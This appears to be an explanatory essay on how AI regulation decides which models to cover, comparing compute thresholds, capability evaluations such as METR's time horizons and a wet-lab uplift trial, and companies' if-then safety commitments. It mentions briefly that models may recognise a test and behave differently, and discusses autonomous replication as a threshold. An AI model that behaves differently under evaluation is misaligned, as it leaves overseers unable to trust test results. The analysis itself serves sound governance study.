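Specialised models can be powerful in one field with little compute. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biology, such as those that predict protein shapes, need roughly 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. The abilities of these tools depend more on data quality, and researchers know much less about how they improve with scale. A regulator can learn almost nothing about these tools from a compute threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

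President Biden's executive order tried to solve this with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Hooker notes that at least one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold, and that several others came within a factor of ten, without appearing to pose a distinctly different risk from earlier models. At the price given above, 10²³ operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The threshold would also miss a general model that learned a good deal of biology without being trained "primarily" on it.

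### Hooker's case and the reply

Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, concluded in July 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere made the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The company develops language models, so it has a stake in how governments regulate them.

Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models have improved. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which had 22 times as many parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times as much training text uses the same compute. Most of the models were also well below the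 legal thresholds, so the comparisons show that compute is a loose guide to ability, but not that the thresholds missed dangerous models.

Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Researchers can forecast how a model's loss will fall as compute increases, but specific abilities often improve erratically, although programming has been fairly predictable. The forecasts often rest on fewer than 100 models, and they are least reliable over the years-long horizon that policymakers need. To justify a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a government would need to know roughly which dangerous abilities appear at that level, and Hooker found that no government had explained its choice of number.

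Heim and Koessler replied in August 2024, accepting many of these facts but disagreeing about what a threshold is for. They thought it should only identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that other tests should determine what safeguards those models need. A crude measure is acceptable if the duties attached to it are easy to meet and the developer can drop them once the model proves harmless. Better measures of risk are not available before training, when some precautions have to begin. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought post-training improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

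This answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models well, since such a mistake leads to some extra paperwork and testing. It is less convincing when thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold never gets the closer look. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could leave a margin of about an order of magnitude for future post-training improvements. If Epoch's tenfold estimate is right, reasoning methods used up that margin within about a year.

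Later evidence therefore supports Hooker on how quickly the relationship between compute and capability can change. It also undermines a common defence of thresholds. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, another Transformer article, argues for them on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. But GPT-5 was still a very large model by most standards, and a threshold well below the frontier would probably have caught it, which is all that Heim and Koessler ask of a first filter.

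### Proposals to cover inference

Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the former US order attach no duties to inference. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls on how people use models. For example, cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who buy large amounts of inference, much as banks do for account holders. Fifteen of the paper's twenty controls rely on technology that large companies already use commercially.

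That figure is for a company that cooperates and users of modest skill. Ansari judged none of the controls adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and controls at a cloud company do not affect people who run open models on their own computers. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

A numerical trigger based on inference compute would be hard to define. A million short answers from the 405-billion-parameter model take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, a thousand times as many as one user's hundred long attempts at a single problem. A threshold on total inference would therefore mostly identify popular models. A threshold on compute per task would better reflect what a single user can do with the model, but it would not distinguish a mathematician from somebody planning an attack. Either trigger would apply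 after release, too late for precautions needed during training.

### Moving the threshold

The obvious remedy for drift is to change the threshold. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are legal changes the Act empowers it to make. California's annual review can only recommend a change.

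Whether the EU's threshold should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to cover. To keep covering the same level of capability, it would have to fall as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, it would reach 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years and 1.2 × 10²³ after four, almost as low as the EU's 10²³ line for general-purpose models. To cover only the largest training runs, the threshold would have to rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in their compute at about fivefold a year, which would take the threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁶ after two years, 225 times as high as the threshold for constant capability at that point.

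Heim and Koessler call this a regulatory dilemma. They think the threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, because society may also get better at defending itself. They add that regulators could raise the threshold if they learn that the models it covers pose little risk.

Changing the threshold in either direction makes it harder for developers to plan. Suppose a company intends to train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations next year. That is below the EU's current threshold, but if the threshold were cut to 3.3 × 10²⁴, the law would cover the model. If compliance takes nine months, the company has to start before it knows whether the Commission will lower the threshold. A developer planning to use 10²⁶ operations doesn't have this problem, because it is covered either way.

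Regulators can protect developers by giving notice of a new threshold, but the threshold then lags further behind the technology. With yearly reviews and nine months' notice, a new threshold could take effect up to 21 months after the change that prompted it. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall nearly sevenfold at a rate of threefold a year, or between twofold and 34-fold at the extremes of Tadepalli's range.

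A schedule published in advance, such as cutting the threshold by two-thirds every January, would remove the uncertainty for developers, but the regulator would have to guess the rate of progress. After two years, the highest and lowest rates in Tadepalli's range imply thresholds that differ by a factor of 25.

Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5% to 10%. European statistics similarly set the poverty line at 60% of median income. Regulators would have a fairly predictable workload, but a developer could not know its model's rank until it knew what its rivals had released. The number of models examined would also depend on which models the regulator included. Adding 1,000 trivial models to a list of 1,000 would expand the top 5% from 50 models to 100, so 50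 more models would be examined even though they had not changed.

Another possibility is effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in algorithms. It is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, partly because nobody can measure that performance until there is a model to test.

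US controls on AI chips show how quickly officials can update a limit when they give little weight to companies' planning. After the government restricted exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed two chips, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department announced a ban on those too, which took effect in less than a week. The commerce secretary warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". That uncertainty was useful because she wanted to discourage such redesigns. A safety threshold, however, has to give developers time to prepare, and a company that needs nine months to secure its servers cannot respond to a new threshold in a week.

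## Capability evaluations as triggers

Capability evaluations should track danger more closely than compute thresholds do, because a good test would reveal a dangerous model however little compute its developer had used to train it. But evaluators cannot test for the feared harm itself, so they have to test for something related and infer from the result whether the model could cause the harm. By 2026 this had become hard for the most advanced models.

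### From a feared harm to a score

Suppose a government fears that a model will help someone carry out a biological attack they could not have managed alone. To turn this fear into a trigger, drafters first describe a capability that would contribute to such an attack. Evaluators then choose tasks that represent the capability and score the model's performance on them. Finally, someone judges whether the score means that the model has the capability.

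The capability a trigger describes covers only some of the ways the harm could come about. A biological attack takes money, materials and an ability to avoid attention as well as expertise, and a model could help with those too. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that the new threshold depends only on whether a model can "substitute for the scarce human expertise". thezvi accepts this as the main scenario but worries about ignoring the others.

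The choice of tasks also limits what an evaluation can show. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use exam questions or laboratory work with harmless materials. An exam question about a failed experiment tests whether a model knows the answer, but not whether a beginner would think to ask the question, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a right one.

A pass/fail score depends on the pass mark, the number of attempts and the tools allowed. It also leaves out partial progress, so a person who fails at the last of ten steps gets the same score as one who never starts.

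The last step is to judge what the score means. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. If people with a model succeed 1.4 times as often as people without one, an evaluator still has to decide whether that is significant. Models with similar benchmark scores can also perform differently on real work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026) gave both models tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable scored 17 points higher on average, and neither model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

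If each of the four steps is sound 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are sound only about 66% of the time.

### Ruling a danger out

Evaluators can avoid some of this uncertainty with a simpler check, called a rule-out test. They test whether the new model can do something that any dangerous model could do, and if it fails, they conclude that it has not reached the threshold. For example, a model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses will not be able to guide a beginner through making one.

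Passing the test shows much less than failing it. Someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length could not swim the Channel either.

Suppose evaluators think a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would pass their test 98% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 0.7%. If it passes, the chance rises to

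(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45%.

That is a reason for concern, but the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The test also becomes less useful as models learn more biology. Once harmless models pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 20.5%. Evaluators call a test saturated when nearly every new model passes it.

#### How many failures are enough

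A model that fails once might succeed on the next try. If it succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of no successes in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators usually ask which values of p would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely, and rule those out. The highest value that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Tries, all failed | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
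|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

No successes in 60 tries is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 5%. Whether that is reassuring depends on how the harm would happen. At a 5% rate, someone who can try 20 times and recognise a success has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one. If the harm requires five successes in a row with no second chances, the probability is about three in ten million.

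Sixty tries can also provide much less evidence when they repeat the same few tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, runs each of its tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. If a model's results are that consistent, 60 failures on ten tasks provide little more evidence than ten independent failures, and the model might still be able to do about a quarter of all such tasks.

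The arithmetic also assumes that evaluators measured the model's full ability. A model may fail because it refused to answer, reached a limit on how much it could reason, or lacked a tool that customers will later have. METR tries to prevent such failures by first adjusting the software around each model on practice tasks. It also checks afterwards whether the limits on the model's work were high enough. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which would make a failure weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

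### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, although Anthropic had not established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these safeguards, known as ASL-3, which are meant to protect the model against theft and stop people from using it to cause catastrophic harm.

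Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 safeguards. It would keep testing the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that a model in the near future might.

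The policy required ASL-3 for a model that reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. On a literal reading, Anthropic's uncertainty about Opus 4 may have been enough to make the safeguards compulsory. The company nevertheless presented them as a proactive step, which the policy allowed because Anthropic could apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed.

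A trigger can depend on whether a model has a capability, or on whether the company has enough evidence to show that it doesn't. The second kind is easier to use beforehand, because a developer can notice with one model that its argument for safety is getting weak and prepare for the next, as Anthropic did after Sonnet 3.7. But outsiders cannot settle whether such a trigger has been met without knowing how much proof the company requires. It also catches more and more harmless models as tests become saturated.

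In May 2025, Anthropic could still determine that some models needed different safeguards. It released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together, with Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard and Sonnet 4 under the older, weaker ASL-2 standard.

OpenAI has made similar decisions. When it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and other software by itself, in July 2025, it treated the system as having reached the "High" level in biology and chemistry, while saying that it had no definitive evidence of this. It did the same in February 2026 for the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Readers can therefore find out when the company stopped ruling out that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, but not when a model first crossed it.

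### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed an important threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In a February 2026 post announcing a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that this had mostly not happened. Some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but the company remained substantially unsure whether they had passed them. It had added safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it hard to convince others.

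Anthropic gave biology as an example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, but those results weren't enough to argue strongly that the risks were high either. To learn more, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that developers had more powerful models by the time the studies finished.

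#### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic did not name the trial, but it was probably the one published six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, was one of the trial's funders, and Hong and colleagues thank four Anthropic employees for helping with the design and operations.

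The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their developers' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests.

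Participants had up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together represent the laboratory work of producing a virus. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session.

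People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Of the 22 stages tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of people with models than of people without them. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

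The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests because so few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% to complete them without a model and 40.4% with one. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that models did not help.

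How this result applies to a threshold depends on what "significantly help" means. If it means tripling a beginner's chance of success on a typical task, a judge could conclude that the models of mid-2025 fell short. If it means a 50% increase in that chance, a judge could not conclude anything, because the interval includes both larger increases and no increase. Anthropic's threshold contained no number, so it could not be used to decide between these readings.

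The trial shows that the tasks used to test a capability can differ greatly from the capability as described. Leading models had already outperformed experts on difficult biology benchmarks. But in the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people who used models became less confident in them over the weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas beginners may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. However, participants had only four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models.

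#### Results about older models

The available models changed during the trial. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By then they had spent most of their sessions with older models. When Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, both companies had released stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

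Because of this delay, slow studies, unlike quick rule-out tests, are better at showing that models have reached a threshold than at showing that they have not. If a trial finds that an old model gives beginners substantial help, newer models probably do too, so the finding remains useful. But if a trial finds little help, a newer model may already have made the finding obsolete.

Computer-based studies are easier to run than laboratory trials, but they also take time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a scientific background, who did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, typically did one longer coding task each. Such a study can show whether beginners get better answers with a model's help, but it doesn't test the manual work that most participants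 in the laboratory failed at.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

A pass mark shows only whether a model passed or failed. METR instead places models on a continuous scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than the expert.

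To estimate a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

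A time horizon could make a good trigger because its growth has been steady enough to forecast. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, if a trigger were set at 32 hours and the best model were at eight, developers would have about 14 months before a model reached it.

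However, growth has sped up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months as of November 2026. At that rate, the same two doublings would take about seven months, less than the nine months the developer in the earlier example needs to secure its servers. Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar mistake in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra's central forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

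The trend is also more reliable than the figure for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, since METR bases some of them on few attempts or on estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error affects every model equally, a forecaster can tolerate it because the slope of the trend stays the same, but it could still reverse a ruling on whether a model passed 32 hours.

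Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who sets a trigger by extrapolating from the easier stretch would expect a model to reach it sooner than it does.

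### When the tasks run out

The reliability of a time horizon estimate depends on the test's tasks of about that length. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its newly enlarged collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete. The estimate for Opus 4.6 a few weeks later had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. METR estimated the model's time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

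METR needs tasks that a model often fails to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a collection has five tasks longer than 16 hours and a model completes all of them. By the same arithmetic as for the 60 failures, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. A model at 55% has a horizon only slightly longer than those tasks, while a model close to 100% might have a horizon of several hundred hours. More runs of the same five tasks would hardly help, so METR would need longer tasks.

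The confidence interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon would be too wide to settle many triggers. With horizons doubling every four months, AI models could have crossed a 24-hour trigger about five months before METR tested Mythos Preview, or they could still have been six months away from crossing it. METR could not have said with 95% confidence that the model had passed even a 12-hour trigger.

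Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. If two experts each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours, METR has to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work before it tests a single model. So for many of the longest tasks, evaluators estimate how long a human would take instead of measuring it. At the recent pace of AI progress, doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps a set of tasks useful for only about four more months.

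METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it doesn't evaluate every model. When it last updated its public list of time horizons, in May 2026, it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A law with a trigger based on time horizons would need to specify what happens when nobody has measured a model's time horizon.

### Work that is hard to mark

METR updated its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. The updated tests include much longer tasks, and Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the human completion times in the updated tests are estimates.

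The update also includes tasks without a checkable answer. Software can confirm that a program works, but not that a research idea is worth pursuing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

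Work of this kind may be closer to what a trigger is meant to capture. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original collection. Faisal also cites a calculation that the investor Ramez Naam made from internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam put the time horizon for real work, at an 80% success rate, at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If Naam is right, a trigger that uses METR's scale could fire long before models can do real work of that length.

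Different tests can also give different measures of how far one model is ahead of another. thezvi reports that an unreleased model in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. thezvi suspects the index understates the model's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it many general skills. A trigger based on the index could miss an advance that was obvious to the people working with the model.

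Tests that rely on human judgement may fit the concern better, but they are harder to settle. METR's researchers considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In November 2026, a trigger that required a model to design a useful evaluation would not have fired, but one that required performance above METR's bar might have, depending on who was marking.

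## If-then commitments by AI companies

Several AI companies have promised, in published safety policies, to act on the results of capability tests. Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the form of these promises in 2023 and later described it in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains that the developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or development if they are not ready.

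Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire, and companies call it a capability threshold. His main example is a model that could, through conversation, give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model must offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause at the first warning signs, because by the time a model has the capability, the developer is already storing it.

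Karnofsky saw several advantages in fixing the response beforehand. People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can make the same promise, because it requires strong safeguards only when the danger comes. Those who doubt it ever will can expect to pay for little more than testing. Evaluators can use the promise to work out what their tests need to detect. A company that forecasts its own progress can also work out when it will need each safeguard, and hire people in time. It is also easier to agree on a burdensome response before anyone has a finished model to sell.

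### What the promise demands of its definition

This compromise lasts only if both sides later agree on whether the capability has arrived. If the wording leaves that unclear, they have only postponed their argument until the developer has the most money at stake.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed five tests for a good tripwire. It should describe a plausible way for a model to cause harm. The harm should be very large, with a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The capability should be one that might appear fairly soon. The safeguards it requires should be difficult to put in place, because a company can adopt easy ones now. Finally, the tripwire should be specific enough to guide the design of what Karnofsky calls a limit eval.

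A limit eval is the hardest relevant test that evaluators could run within a year or so. In the weapons example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well, no practical test could show that it is safe, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume that it may well have the capability and act accordingly. Evaluators can also design rule-out tests that are easier to run, using tasks that any model able to pass the limit eval could do.

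This was a sensible answer to a problem he foresaw, that easy tests would stop providing reassurance as models improved. But the 2025 laboratory trial described in the previous section was close to a limit eval for part of the weapons example. Its result was neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so a promise also needs a rule for such results.

Karnofsky proposes a buffer against late warnings, in which developers act when tests suggest that a capability is near instead of waiting until it is present. The buffer has to cover the time needed to put the response in place, so a developer must be able to estimate how far its models will advance in that time.

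### How three companies worded their thresholds

Karnofsky quotes the thresholds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used in 2023 and 2024. All three covered biological weapons, and whether a model met each one depended on how the reader interpreted an adverb.

| Company | Condition | Compared with | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Meaningfully improved assistance" that enables anyone with basic training to create a threat | Nothing stated | No release if the risk after safeguards is above "medium"; no further development if it is above "high" |
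| Google DeepMind | "Significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats | "Other means" | Safeguards chosen case by case |
| Anthropic | Access would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe | Search engines and textbooks of the time | A defined set of stronger safeguards, with a pause if they were not ready |

What a model is compared with matters as much as the adverb in the threshold. Suppose 5% of beginners succeed at some task with textbooks, 15% with a rival's model and 18% with a new model. The new model more than triples their chances compared with textbooks, but raises them by only a fifth compared with the rival's model. If "other means" includes other companies' models, DeepMind's threshold becomes harder to reach whenever a rival releases a better model, even though the wording stays the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)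 avoids this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

The companies also differed in how firmly they committed to a response. OpenAI's response was definite, but it depended on a second judgement, because a model that was dangerous on its own could still qualify for release if OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough. Google DeepMind said that it would pause "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. With that alternative available, outsiders would have found it hard to show that it had broken its promise.

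Some of these differences remained in later wording, including OpenAI's and DeepMind's 2025 cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's threshold is based on what a model can do, which makes it easier to test before release. DeepMind's threshold is closer to the real concern because it is based on the extra harm to expect, but evaluators have to predict how attackers and defenders will behave to apply it.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

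Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and its changes are the easiest to track because it has a changelog. By July 2026 the company had revised it eight times, and six of those revisions changed at least one capability threshold.

#### Fixed tests and a sixfold buffer

The first version relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance and its board approved. They included a safety buffer, so that a model would fail the company's check while it was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of real concern. (Effective compute, as explained earlier, adjusts training compute for better algorithms.)

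A later version of the policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. But Anthropic planned its full tests around fourfold increases in effective compute. A model might fall just short of the warning level at one test and have nearly four times the effective compute needed to reach it by the next. The remaining 1.5-fold buffer would last just over two months, too short for a safeguard that takes nine months.

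In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both the fixed tests and the sixfold figure with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off safeguards too early. It also thought the science of evaluation was too immature for it to specify how large a buffer should be.

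This wording later left it unclear whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. Anyone with the results could have checked whether a model had passed one of the fixed tests.

#### From threshold to checkpoint

The same revision changed the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep going without human help. Under the first version, this ability would trigger stronger safeguards. The revision made it a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations. The company said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but no longer thought this level of ability called for stronger safeguards.

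Outsiders had already disagreed about what the original threshold required. One critic thought that a model completing half of a set of autonomy tasks would automatically need the stronger safeguards, and accused Anthropic of ignoring the threshold. The critic withdrew the accusation on the day the revision appeared, after concluding that the policy had been ambiguous. No model had reached the threshold, so the dispute was only about its wording.

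#### Two revisions before the first use

Anthropic revised the policy twice in spring 2025. On 31 March it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time.

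Anthropic justified the two changes by saying that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks that ASL-3 was meant to address. Either reason may be right. But the company relaxed the standard days before having to meet it, and outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something about the risk or had found the standard hard to meet.

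#### Strong arguments and conditional pauses

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Earlier versions matched future capabilities with sets of required safeguards, although Anthropic had left the highest sets largely undefined. The new version recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. For the threshold on known chemical and biological weapons, for example, the argument has to show that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

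In Kaplow's terms, this replaced a rule with a standard. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. It promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do, but most of the stronger measures are now recommendations for the whole industry.

The company also stopped implying that it would pause whenever it could not keep the risk acceptably low. It still promises to delay in two situations, both requiring a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, Anthropic's precautions fall short of its competitors', and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make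 a strong argument for safety.

These are still if-then commitments, but the condition now includes facts about other companies. Anthropic can test its own model, but it usually cannot see what models its rivals are training or how well they protect them. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. A commitment that depends on this information may never take effect, even if the danger is real.

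### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the zone of ambiguity had weakened its public case for action, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth and against regulation, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. As an example of such a safeguard, it cited the highest security level defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would defeat their purpose.

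A collective action problem underlies these reasons. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The original policy had successes. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, count eleven other companies that eventually followed in their paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They initially disliked the new version of the policy but came to see it more favourably.

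Williams and Freund worry mainly that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and a real pause would have been a believable warning to everyone else. A report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk but defends the release would have much less effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new transparency measures. The measures include regular reports on overall risk and a public list of safety goals, but Anthropic still sets the goals and judges its own progress.

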